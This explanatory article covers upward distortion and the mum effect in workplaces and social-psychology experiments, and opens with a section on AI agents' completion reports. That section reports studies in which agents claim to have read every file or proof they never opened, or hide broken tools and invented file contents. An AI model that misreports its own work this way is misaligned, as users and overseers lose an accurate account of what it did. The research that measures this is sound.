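# Upward distortion and the mum effect in organizational reporting and in AI agents' completion reports

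## What a report to a superior is and how it can mislead

Upward distortion occurs when a subordinate changes or omits information in a report to a superior, making matters look better than the subordinate's information warrants. Sociologists and management researchers have long studied it in human organizations, where an employee may play down a delay or leave a failure out of a status update. Social psychologists study a related tendency called the mum effect, in which people are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, even when they did nothing to cause it. More recently, AI researchers have found a similar pattern in AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks with tools such as file readers and web search. Agents that fail at a task or finish only part of it often report success.

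People and agents clearly share a situation in which someone delegates work to them, does not watch them do it, and judges it by their report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call the simplest form of this a binary superior-subordinate structure, in which a human gives a high-level instruction and waits for the outcome while the agent handles everything in between.

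### Who reports to whom

A worker agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a delegated task and reports back to a person or another agent. Its completion report is the final message, where it says what it did and whether the task is finished. The transcript is the stored record of its actions, tool calls and results. Anyone with access to the transcript can use it to check the report.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A customer can check that without reading the transcript. But if the task is to read something and report on it, the only product is the report, so only the transcript can show whether the agent did the reading.

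Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that programmers rarely follow each action of an agent, so its report often becomes the main account of what changed. Guo and colleagues go further and treat the transcript as hidden from the user. This is a simplification when the user is a person, since coding tools commonly store the transcript and a patient user could read it.

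A superior that is itself a program is more likely to depend on the report alone. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task among worker agents and combines their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a piece of research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and compiles an answer from what they return. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building software, the parent agent receives only a subagent's final message, without the tool calls or their results. The software marks the output as partial when a subagent reaches its turn limit, but if the subagent simply stops early, the parent has little but the message to go by.

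Developers train these agents partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. A grader that cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished can end up rewarding whatever looks like success to it.

### Three reports on the same work

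Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 source files of a payments program for security faults, and to state how it scoped the review. The agent opens 25 files, finds two faults and stops. It could then write any of these:

- An admission: "I found two faults. I read 25 of the 40 files. I did not open the 15 files in the export and reporting folders, so treat those as unreviewed."
- An omission: "I reviewed the payments program, including login, card handling and refunds, and found two faults."
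- An overclaim: "I read all 40 files in full and found two faults."

An agent can report the same work and findings in three ways. An admission discloses that the work is incomplete or failed. An omission leaves this out without expressly claiming that the work is complete. An overclaim says the agent did work that, according to the transcript, it did not do. Omissions and overclaims both count as misleading reports.

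This classification comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents' reports on five file-review tasks with the transcripts. The real cases resemble the invented ones. Claude Opus 5, asked whether a payments service was ready for release, opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". It missed a defect that the researchers had planted in one of the 46 files it never opened. On the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 of them unopened, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Opus 5 also wrote one of the admissions. When asked to vet 240 mathematical proofs, it reported that it had read 74 of them line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm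 telling you". The labels therefore apply to individual reports, and one model's reports can receive different labels.

The test for an unopened file is lenient. An agent gets credit for a whole file if the results of its tool calls include even one line that occurs in no other file. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs. It had seen part of every proof but only 57% of the lines, and its review counts as complete under this rule. A stricter rule would find more overclaims.

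The line between omission and overclaim is somewhat blurred. Smyth and colleagues used a language model to classify the reports, running it eight times on each of the 774 incomplete reviews. It gave the same verdict every time for 705 of them. For 43 of the other 69, the verdict varied between overclaim and omission. That is a good reason to count the two together, since either way the user is likely to believe that the agent read everything. How much an omission should count against an agent depends on the request. These agents were told to state their scope, so those that didn't mention the gap left out something they had been directly asked for. If nobody had asked, "I reviewed the program" might pass as ordinary loose talk.

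### The formal definition

Guo and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ (tau) the transcript and *R* the final report. A function Φ (phi) judges success: it takes the goal together with either the transcript or the report, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The report misleads when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

that is, when success judged from the report exceeds success judged from the transcript. Because Φ has only two values, this happens in exactly one case, with a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right.

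The goal in the 40-file review is to review all 40 files, so the transcript yields 0 whatever the agent writes. The overclaim yields 1, so the inequality holds and the report misleads. The admission yields 0, which is not greater than 0, so the report does not mislead, even though the task failed just as badly. The omission yields 1 for a reader who takes silence for completion and 0 for a reader suspicious enough to ask about the other files.

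In their tests, Guo and colleagues treated an agent's silence about a problem as a claim of success. They gave agents tasks with broken tools, missing files or unusable documents, and their judge looked for any mention of the problem or of where the answer had really come from. An agent that invented a file's contents still counted as honest if it hinted anywhere, even inside the invented file, that the contents were synthetic. Even by this lenient standard, the eleven models concealed the problem more than half the time, on average, in each of the five kinds of task.

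The formula is coarse, since an agent that opened 39 files and an agent that opened none both get a 0 from the transcript. The result also depends on how the goal is stated. Suppose the user only wanted to learn of serious faults, and all of them were in the 25 files that the agent opened. Then the work succeeded, Φ returns 1 on both sides, and the false sentence "I read all 40 files" passes the test. The sentence fails under Smyth and colleagues' definition, which compares the report with what the agent did, regardless of whether the result was any good. Yang and colleagues also separate the accuracy of a report from the success of the work, since an agent can report accurately on an unfinished task or inaccurately on a successful one. The formula is suitable for testing whether a user comes away thinking that a failed task succeeded, but comparing the report with the agent's actions is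 a better test of whether a user can rely on the agent's account of its own work.

### Error, lying and hallucination

A report can be false without being distorted. A careless agent that opened 25 files might report 23 one time and 27 another. Such errors tend to cancel out over many reports, whereas distortion leans towards the better-looking account. Establishing distortion therefore requires many reports in which errors could have gone either way.

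That last condition is easy to overlook. In a task that no agent can complete, Φ(τ, *g*) is always 0, so every mismatch is upward and random errors would be counted as deception. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 false or unsupported claims by coding agents and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task. They had collected claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded. Users have little reason to challenge an agent that understates its work, so the figure describes only the false claims that users catch. Smyth and colleagues set tasks that agents could finish, so an agent could have claimed too little, but they passed only the incomplete reviews to their judge and did not count such cases.

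Random error is still a poor explanation of the extreme reports. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full, which is too large a gap to be a miscount.

To lie, a person must believe a statement is false and intend the hearer to accept it. Upward distortion requires only that the account look better than the subordinate's information warrants. A project manager distorts without lying if she reports that the schedule will hold because she has come to believe it, despite the figures she has. If she exaggerates her difficulties to get an easier target next year, she is lying but not distorting upward. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception" but say that their definition does not presume a maliciously learned policy, and Smyth and colleagues designed theirs so that nobody has to infer intent. That seems wise, since it is far easier to tell from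 a transcript what an agent did than what, if anything, it intended.

The phrase "the subordinate's information" excludes errors that an agent only passes on. If a testing tool wrongly reports that all tests passed, an agent that repeats the result is mistaken but has not distorted anything. A case from Yang and colleagues is harder to classify. A user complained of missing tables in a database, and the agent added some code and wrote that "This ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only then did the agent re-examine its code and find that it discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but it had not established that the edit would work. Yang and colleagues count such claims as unfaithful, though they distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts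 from claims that only go beyond it. A claim that goes beyond the evidence in the flattering direction is upward distortion, whether or not it is intentional.

Hallucination is the usual name for the fluent falsehoods that language models produce. Smyth and colleagues distinguish it from overclaiming by what the statement is checked against. A hallucination conflicts with the input or with general knowledge of the world, while an overclaim conflicts with the record of what the agent did with its tools. The agent normally has that record in its context, which is the text available to the model as it writes. An agent hallucinates if it cites a court case that never took place, and overclaims if it writes that it opened file 31 when its records contain no such step.

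They also distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy, arguing that their prompts expressed no view for a model to echo. This works if sycophancy means agreeing with a stated opinion. The distinction is less clear if sycophancy means, more broadly, a model's tendency to say what its reader seems to want at the expense of accuracy, because anyone who asks for a complete review has already indicated what sort of answer would please them.

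### One's own failure and carried news

The report on the 40 files contains two kinds of bad news. The agent did not cause the security faults, but leaving 15 files unopened was its own failure. People have different reasons for keeping quiet about problems they didn't cause than about their own failures, so evidence about one case may not apply to the other.

Psychologists first demonstrated the mum effect in people relaying news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970. Psychologists often write it as "MUM", which stands for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", according to *It's More Than Self-Presentation*. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, an online summary of the research, says Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude how the recipient had earlier treated the communicator, any role relationship between the two, the communicator's own connection with the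 message, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering it. A report to one's boss involves more or less all of these factors. In a 1979 study, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers went further by leaving postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost, so that whoever found one had no part in the message and did not know the addressee.

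Later researchers extended the term to the workplace. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, use it for a project member's reluctance to report bad news about a project's problems, which that member may well have caused. They also conclude that when an outside vendor is at fault, an employee of the client can become more likely to tell management, provided that the vendor cannot hide the problem entirely.

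Most of the evidence on agents concerns their own failures. Smyth and colleagues provide limited evidence on bad news that the agent did not cause, because they planted defects in the user's files. When agents had read all the evidence for a defect, they reported it 83.2% of the time. This does not test for a mum effect, because the design had no matching good news and the agents may have failed to recognize the defects they did not report. But it gives little sign that agents hold back bad news about the user's files the way they leave out gaps in their own work.

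## The experiments that found the mum effect

Rosen and Tesser first demonstrated the mum effect in a 1970 experiment whose participants thought they had come to compare deodorants for a consumer study. While each one worked, an experimenter came in with a message that another participant, Glen Lester, should call home immediately. Some participants heard that there was very good news for him, and others heard that the news was very bad. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for him, and soon afterwards an actor walked in and introduced himself as Glen Lester.

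Rosen and Tesser wanted to know how much of the message participants would pass on and whether they would need prompting. The actor waited about a minute and then remarked that the call made him anxious, according to Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a summary by psychology students at the University of Warwick. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) adds that he asked whether the participant knew anything else about the call.

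Participants with bad news generally told Glen Lester about the call but left out that the news was bad. Head and colleagues report that 35 of the 36 participants told him there was a message. But even after he asked, only 26% of those with bad news told him what kind of news it was, compared with 82% of those with good news. The percentages fit 5 people out of 19 and 14 out of 17, so the experiment was small, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. According to the Decision Lab, nine participants with good news and two with bad news delivered the whole message as soon as he came in.

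### What the design excluded

Earlier experiments left more room for other explanations. In 1960, Keith Davis and Edward Jones had participants read an abusive evaluation aloud to the person it described. Participants who expected no later chance to explain themselves softened it more. But they may have done so because the evaluation was insulting, not just because it was bad news.

None of those reasons applied to the message for Glen Lester, a stranger whose news had nothing to do with the participants. In Rosen and Tesser's questionnaire, participants with bad news felt as responsible for passing it on as those with good news, and both groups were confident that they had understood it. The difference between the groups was therefore not due to a weaker sense of responsibility or uncertainty about the message.

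However, the design could not show that keeping quiet was a mistake. Participants knew the news was bad but not what had happened, and some may reasonably have thought that a man should hear bad news from his family.

In 1972, Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee tested whether people dislike talking about misfortune regardless of who is listening. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. The actors left, a call came with the news, and one of them returned. When the person the news concerned returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned, 85% of participants said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. Head and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to share bad news only when the listener is the one affected.

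Evidence from a real workplace is harder to interpret. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, describes a 1971 study by Tesser, Rosen and Tesser at an agency that gave aid to disabled people. Staff took longer to convey denials of aid than approvals. This fits the mum effect, but the study would not have established it, because staff may have had ordinary reasons to spend longer on a denial, such as checking it or working out how to justify it.

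### Why people might keep mum

Tesser and Rosen reviewed the research in 1975 and offered several possible causes:

- Messengers may feel guilty about bringing the news, or about having escaped the misfortune themselves.
- They may want to avoid their own discomfort, since breaking bad news properly means putting on a grave mood and perhaps sharing in the other person's distress.
- They may be concerned for the recipient and not want to upset them.
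- They may fear that the recipient will dislike them for it.
- They may be unsure of the norms, including whether it is their place to tell.

Tesser and Rosen also suggested that people prefer to say what they think the listener wants to hear. This nearly restates the effect, although it leaves open whether they do so for the listener's sake or their own.

Guilt and sympathy should still make people reluctant to give bad news when nobody is watching, but fear of making a bad impression should ease. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested this in 1987 by having participants tell an actor that he or she had either excelled at or failed what seemed to be an intelligence test. Some participants believed that the actor could see them, and others believed that the actor could not. Those who had to report a failure and believed they were visible took the longest to speak. The other three groups did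 not differ significantly from one another, so participants who believed they were unseen reported failure about as readily as success.

Bond and Anderson concluded that hesitating to give bad news is a public display. In their account, people delay to avoid seeming callous and feel little discomfort in private. If so, the delay is partly a courtesy, and it also warns the listener that something unpleasant is coming. Concealing the news is quite different, though both count as a mum effect.

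Dibble doubted that this ruled out sympathy. Bond and Anderson's participants were strangers to the test-taker, and people presumably care more about upsetting their friends. Sympathy may also be weaker when two people can't see each other, so hiding the messenger could reduce both motives. Dibble also cited a 1973 experiment in which people passed on more bad news to an attractive recipient than to an unattractive one. That would be odd if they mainly feared the recipient's disapproval, since most people would rather be liked by someone attractive.

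*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* found that people returned lost postcards more often when they carried good news than bad, although only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. This is also hard to reconcile with Bond and Anderson's explanation that people withhold bad news to make a good impression, since someone who finds a stranger's postcard has no obvious person to impress.

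### Friends, strangers and mockery

Dibble's first experiment compared friends with strangers. He recruited 165 pairs of women, and one woman in each pair marked the other's "social perception test" and told her the result. The test was fake, and Dibble had replaced the real answer sheet with one that scored either 85% or 30%. The marker had read that a low score might mean the test-taker was socially awkward.

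Markers took an average of 136.6 seconds to begin reporting a low score to someone and 100.2 seconds to begin reporting a high one. They were about 14 seconds slower to give a low score to a stranger than to a friend, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. If sympathy were the main cause of the delay, they should have been slower with friends.

Dibble started the stopwatch when the marker received the answer sheet, so the times include the marking. He doubted that putting crosses beside a few more answers could take 30 seconds, but he also noticed that women with a low score to deliver reported double-checking their marking much more often. The 36-second gap may therefore include time spent checking, which is different from reluctance to speak, even if the unwelcome result is what prompts the extra checking.

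For his second study, Dibble reviewed videotapes of these conversations and found behavior that the mum effect would not predict. Of the 87 women with a low score to report, 31 made fun of the test-taker, and 27 of those 31 were talking to a friend. One said, "Some bad news. You're an idiot!" Another 11 women, all delivering a low score, cast doubt on the test with remarks such as "It's probably rigged". They were about equally likely to do this with a friend as with a stranger.

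Dibble thought that the teasing counted against sympathy as the main cause, because a woman who was worried about hurting her friend would be unlikely to call her an idiot. A woman who knows her friend well can predict how the friend will take a joke, so she has less reason to fear her reaction. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), the published account of both studies, likewise describes the data as more consistent with self-presentation (managing the impression one makes). The teasing is rather weak evidence for this, because friends also tease each other to make a bad result seem trivial, and low scores on a silly test of photographs probably are trivial. The remarks about the test are more interesting for the study of reporting, since they show people giving an accurate number and then inviting the listener to ignore it.

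Dibble later reached the opposite conclusion. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, he asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's score on an exam the friend had to pass to graduate. The friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. Among the 309 students in the analysis, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. How the friend asked made no detectable difference.

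Dibble then compared how well three fears predicted reluctance. With the other two fears held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in fear of distressing the friend went with an increase of 0.79 standard deviations in reluctance. The corresponding figure was 0.12 for fear of being blamed and −0.12 for fear of making a bad impression, though the last was not statistically significant.

These results seem to support concern for the recipient as the explanation, but Dibble points out that the students only reported how they would feel, whereas the earlier experiments measured what people did. Bond and Anderson had suspected that people prefer to explain their silence as caring, and a questionnaire lets them do so. The three fears also tended to occur together, which makes their separate contributions harder to estimate.

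The two sets of results may both be right. A messenger could feel bad for the recipient whatever the circumstances but hesitate more when someone is watching. In Sussman and Sproull's experiment, *Straight Talk* (1999), 117 people gave good or bad news to a supposed student. Dibble reports that those who gave bad news by email did so more fully and with less distortion than those who gave it face to face, which fits this explanation. Distance from the recipient seems to make people more candid even if it doesn't make the task more pleasant. None of these experiments isolates guilt or uncertainty about norms, so those causes remain plausible but largely untested.

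### Is bad news slowed or good news hastened?

People may pass on good news more readily than bad because they are reluctant to share bad news, or because they are eager to share good news and treat bad news like any other information. Comparing only good and bad news doesn't show which explanation is right. In *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* (2007), Uysal and Öner-Özkan asked 275 students how likely they would be to pass on news, and warned against assuming that the two motives are simply opposites.

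Dibble's third study added news that was neither good nor bad. The messenger sat across a table from the test-taker and typed the test-taker's answers into a laptop, which displayed a random score between 10 and 90, labelled inferior, average or superior. Dibble timed the delay between the score appearing and the messenger's first word, so the measurement excluded time spent marking the test. Across 114 pairs, the average delay was 3.85 seconds for inferior scores, 2.79 for average ones and 2.15 for superior ones. Messengers also rated themselves most reluctant to report inferior scores and least reluctant to report superior ones.

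Dibble and Levine (2010) reported the experiment in *Breaking Good and Bad News*. If average scores are truly neutral, people delayed bad news by about a second and delivered good news about two-thirds of a second sooner. Dibble was cautious about treating average scores as neutral, because people may see them as slightly good and slightly bad at the same time. The delay grew fairly steadily as scores fell, with no sudden jump where news became "bad".

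People may also hesitate because bad news is harder to put into words. *Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, Wisner and colleagues, 2015) tested this in two experiments with 135 and 138 participants, some of whom read from a script so they didn't have to compose anything. Both experiments supported the view that the delay serves a purpose in the conversation, which fits Bond and Anderson's idea of hesitation as a display. Again, though, this finding concerns when people start talking, not whether what they say is accurate.

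### Do people really dislike the messenger?

The fear of being disliked for delivering bad news is realistic. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people regard someone who delivers bad news but did not cause it. Warren (2019) describes one of them for the British Psychological Society in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*. A research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague read the number out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did.

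The dislike was specific to the person who delivered the news. When people imagined one nurse telling them a biopsy result while another waited to arrange a follow-up appointment, bad news harmed only their opinion of the nurse who told them. John and colleagues also distinguished this dislike from the annoyance of hearing something one disagrees with.

They think that people look for someone behind a chance event to make sense of it, and the messenger is close at hand. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. Participants also disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. They disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant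 well, which suggests that people dislike messengers partly because they suspect them of bad motives.

Rating someone's likeability had no consequences for participants, and several of the situations were imaginary. *Shifting Blame* reports an experiment with real decisions, in which one person divided an allocation and either that person or a spokesperson announced the division. Recipients could then punish either of them. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished more often and more heavily if a spokesperson announced an unfair division. This seems to be because spokespersons tended to express regret, whereas decision makers explained why the division was necessary. Trying to soften the news may therefore have increased the messenger's punishment.

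All of this concerns recipients. It shows that messengers have something to fear, but not that this fear is what keeps them quiet.

### From strangers to superiors

Glen Lester could not dismiss or promote anyone, so Rosen and Tesser's result shows that people hesitate to pass on bad news even without the pressures of reporting to a boss. Those pressures could add to the hesitation, but a job also brings a duty to report, which could reduce it.

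Two experiments with managerial roles suggest that duty matters. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were instructed to pass a vice president's budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students delivered bad news in person significantly more often than by phone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to use memos for refusals. When the refusal concerned pay rises, they preferred a meeting by two to one. In a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher, superiors gave feedback sooner to subordinates who had performed badly than to those who had performed well. But Dibble cites the same experiment as evidence that people distort negative information to soften it. Managers can evidently give prompt but inaccurate feedback, and an experiment that measured only how soon they gave it would miss the distortion.

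In both of these experiments, the news went from people with more power to people with less, whereas subordinates report upward. Glen Lester would also have found out as soon as he called home, but subordinates often control whether a superior learns of a problem at all. *Exploring Supervisor Responses to Employees Who Share Bad News* (Chamberlin, 2017) starts from the fact that employees may know of mistakes and failures that the responsible supervisor doesn't know about.

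## How subordinates distort reports in workplaces

In 1957, Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations, suggested three conditions under which subordinates pass information upward, which Barndt (1981) summarizes in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*. Subordinates speak up if doing so has no unpleasant consequences for them, if the boss would find out anyway, or if the boss needs the information to deal with his own superiors and would look foolish without it. When an employee makes a mistake that nobody else notices, the first two conditions aren't met, and the third is met only if the mistake is likely to embarrass the boss later.

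Since then, researchers have mostly studied whether subordinates' ambition for promotion, their trust in their superior, and the superior's influence over them affect how accurately they report. William Read examined all three in 1962.

### How much information subordinates leave out

Barndt compared two studies that measured how much information subordinates pass on. In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts had participants play managers in a personnel department. In 1977, for a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, David Boyles and Harvey Wicker ran two experiments in which participants acted out roles in research and development projects. In both studies, independent judges decided beforehand which items were important, so the researchers could count how many important items reached the superior.

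Participants in O'Reilly and Roberts's study passed on 72% of the important information. In Boyles and Wicker's two experiments, participants passed on 63% and 77%. Barndt concluded that supervisors may be missing a quarter or more of the information they need.

Subordinates have to filter some information, because a boss who heard everything would have no time to act on it. Filtering does harm when they leave out the wrong things. The percentages in Boyles and Wicker's study imply that participants passed on only about a third of the unimportant information, so they showed some judgement about what to leave out. O'Reilly and Roberts's participants passed on 73% of all the information and 72% of the important part, so they don't seem to have selected by importance.

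These losses amount to upward distortion only if bad news is lost more often than good news. *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000), a dissertation on deception in organizations, cites O'Reilly and Roberts as evidence of this bias. Barndt similarly concludes from a 1978 study by O'Reilly that even subordinates who trust their superior tend to withhold important unfavourable information.

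The participants in these experiments were role-playing and had no jobs to lose, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much real supervisors miss.

### Ambition for promotion

Read studied 52 pairs of managers in large industrial companies, each a superior and a direct subordinate. He asked both to judge which problems gave the subordinate the most difficulty, and used their agreement to measure how accurately the subordinate reported. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. One would expect this if managers win promotion by appearing to have everything under control.

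John Athanassiades found something similar in two occupational groups in 1973. According to Barndt, people distorted more if they had a strong "ascendancy drive" (a desire to rise in the hierarchy) or felt insecure, and less if they had more autonomy in their work.

Later researchers found less support for ambition as a cause. In O'Reilly's 1978 laboratory and field research on intentional distortion, less ambitious subordinates distorted somewhat less, but the statistical evidence was so weak that he considered ambition unimportant. Hugh Burchette and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 1977 after studying four organizations. In 1980, Gaines found that ambitious subordinates distorted less, the opposite of Read's finding. An earlier experiment by Hubbell partly supports Gaines's result, since participants in a high-ambition condition tended to use more truthful messages than those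 in a low-ambition condition.

Hubbell attributes the studies' conflicting findings to measurement, writing that Gaines distinguished several kinds of distorted message while Read and Athanassiades only asked subordinates whether they distorted information. That explanation doesn't fit Read, who inferred inaccuracy from disagreement between the two managers.

Read's measure has a different weakness. A subordinate and his superior can disagree about which problems are hardest even if the subordinate has reported all of them faithfully. The superior may not have listened, or may once have done the same job and remember it differently. An ambitious subordinate might also see the job differently from his superior for reasons unrelated to his reports.

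Ambition may not have the same effect everywhere. Ambitious managers gain more from looking successful, but they also lose more if someone discovers that they hid a failure. Ambition might therefore encourage distortion where failures are easy to hide and honesty where they are not. Read and Gaines could then both be right about the people they studied. This is speculation, although it fits Simon's suggestion that subordinates speak up when the boss would find out anyway.

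A person's chances of promotion may also affect what they report, whatever their ambition. Harold Kelley in 1951 and Arthur Cohen in 1958 set up hierarchies in the laboratory. Barndt reports that in both studies, people with low status and no prospect of moving up sent their superiors more irrelevant information.

### Trust and influence

The evidence for trust is more consistent. Subordinates who trusted their superior communicated more openly or accurately in studies by Read, by O'Reilly and Roberts, by Burchette and colleagues, and by O'Reilly in 1978. Barndt describes the relationship as strong in all four. Hubbell adds that in Gaines's study and in Roberts and O'Reilly's 1974 paper *Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations*, subordinates withheld more when trust was low.

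A correlation between trust and openness doesn't show which causes the other. Employees who have hidden something may grow wary of the boss who could discover it. People who are content at work may also rate both their boss and their own candour highly, particularly when both ratings are on the same questionnaire. In Hubbell's earlier experiment, participants in the high-trust condition produced more truthful messages, which is some evidence that trust increases openness.

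Hubbell offers two explanations of why trust would have this effect. According to social exchange theory, people return the treatment they receive, so a boss who is honest with subordinates gets honesty back. According to agency theory, the boss wants performance, the subordinate wants rewards such as a raise, and each tries to limit their own risk. Subordinates who trust their boss see less risk in admitting a problem. If a boss is secretive but never punishes anyone for bad news, agency theory suggests that subordinates will be candid, while exchange theory suggests that they will be secretive in return.

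In a 1986 study, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani found that subordinates distorted and withheld more information when their superiors withheld information from them, which fits the exchange explanation. Burchette and colleagues likewise found that employees trusted a superior more if they spent more time with him and got more of their information from him.

Trust may also depend on the organization as a whole. Paul Muchinsky surveyed 695 employees of a large public utility in 1977, according to the Institute for PR's *Organizational Communication*. He found that trust was associated with a better organizational climate, but his evidence that climate also improves accuracy is weak, according to Barndt.

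*The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* surveyed senior civilian employees of the US Department of the Army and used an index to measure how inclined they were to distort bad news for their superiors. It found no conclusive link between this inclination and the quality of the employees' relationships with their superiors, or any of three personality traits, including tolerance of ambiguity. This counts somewhat against trust as an explanation for distortion, though the index was only a proposed measure and may not have captured the tendency well.

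The evidence on influence is weaker. Barndt reports that subordinates communicated more openly with superiors they regarded as influential, though O'Reilly and Burchette and colleagues thought influence much less important than trust. The openness is surprising, since an influential boss can do more damage to a subordinate's career. Subordinates may speak up anyway because he can also do something about a problem. Employees have little reason to risk reporting a shortage of staff to a manager who can't hire anyone.

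### Withholding, vagueness and silence

Subordinates can mislead a superior without saying anything false. Hubbell classifies deceptive messages by the rules of conversation they break, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other to say enough, to tell the truth, to be clear and to keep to the subject. A manager whose project is three weeks late could break these expectations in four ways:

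- She could withhold information by listing the finished parts and leaving out the delay.
- She could distort it by saying that the project is on schedule.
- She could be ambiguous and say that the team is "making good progress".
- She could change the subject.

Applied to an agent's report on its own work, withholding would be an omission, and distortion would usually be an overclaim.

In Hubbell's earlier research, people used all four kinds of message to convey difficult information, though they seldom changed the subject. They also told the truth more often than she expected. Low trust was strongly associated with outright distortion but only weakly with the other three kinds. If that holds in real workplaces, subordinates who trust their boss more may make fewer false statements but still leave things out and speak vaguely.

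Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, offer a theory of why subordinates choose silence or vagueness over open disagreement, which they call the hierarchical mum effect. The theory relies on the sociological idea of face, the public self-image that people claim for themselves and usually help one another maintain. An order threatens the recipient's face because it interferes with their freedom to do as they like. But employees have agreed to take orders in return for pay, so an order from a boss threatens their face less than one from a stranger would.

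Bisel and colleagues propose that criticism is more threatening when an employee criticizes a boss than the reverse, because employees may expect criticism from a boss but bosses generally don't expect it from employees. The employee also wants to protect the boss's image as well as their own, and the boss has power over the employee's job. The employee can avoid the threat by saying nothing or soften it by equivocating (using indirect or ambiguous language). Bisel and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger when the employee and boss are far apart in rank or have a poor working relationship.

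Their article contains nine propositions and no new data, but it cites research that fits the theory. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in 2003, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. The most common reasons were fear of being seen negatively and fear of damaging the relationship. Feeling this way at least once is likely for anyone who has worked for several years, and the figure doesn't show how often employees keep quiet.

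Employees may also be right to think that agreeing with their supervisor helps their careers. Bisel and colleagues cite research in which subordinates who deferred to and agreed with their supervisors got better performance ratings, and tended to get more pay and opportunities for promotion. They acknowledge that this is hard to separate from the effect of doing the job well. Even so, a supervisor who rates agreeable employees highly gives other employees a reason to agree.

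The theory is mainly about disagreement with a boss's instructions or behaviour. Employees who report their own failures are not criticizing the boss, so they have less need to protect the boss's image and more need to protect their own. The two situations overlap when the boss approved the plan that failed. An engineer who says that a system can't handle the expected traffic may be both admitting a mistake in her own work and telling her boss that he chose the wrong design.

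### Managers who believe the good news

In *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish and Robson (2003) studied what staff told senior managers in a health-care organization. They surveyed 146 staff, interviewed 15 in detail and held six focus groups of six people each. Staff gave senior managers little informal feedback, and what they did give was inaccurately positive. The managers didn't know the feedback was distorted and were unwilling to consider the possibility. They also overestimated how much feedback they received, and they discouraged criticism.

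The study covered one organization, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show how distortion can persist. Managers who never hear criticism can't easily tell contented staff from frightened ones, and they have no reason to investigate if they believe people speak freely.

Tourish's *Critical upward communication* describes a senior management team in the health sector that said it wanted its staff to speak up. The team had removed two dissenters from its own ranks, and even the people who reported directly to it were afraid to criticize. When a survey showed that staff did not fully trust information from senior managers, the team rejected the finding and invited a statistician to look for flaws in the data. It readily accepted the survey's favourable findings, though they came from the same methods.

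Subordinates exaggerate how much they agree with their managers, a habit known as ingratiation, and managers generally take it to be sincere. Tourish thinks managers accept this flattery because it agrees with what they already believe about themselves. He has found that managers in workshops readily recognize ingratiation and tell amusing stories about it, but mostly assume they are immune to it.

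Tourish also cites a study that asked managers and subordinates how often subordinates gave feedback. The two groups agreed on how often it was positive, but managers thought negative feedback was much more frequent than subordinates did. He suggests that managers remember criticism vividly because it is rare, and so come to think it is common. Another possibility is that managers hear criticism in remarks that subordinates consider neutral. Either way, managers who hear very little bad news could sincerely say they hear plenty.

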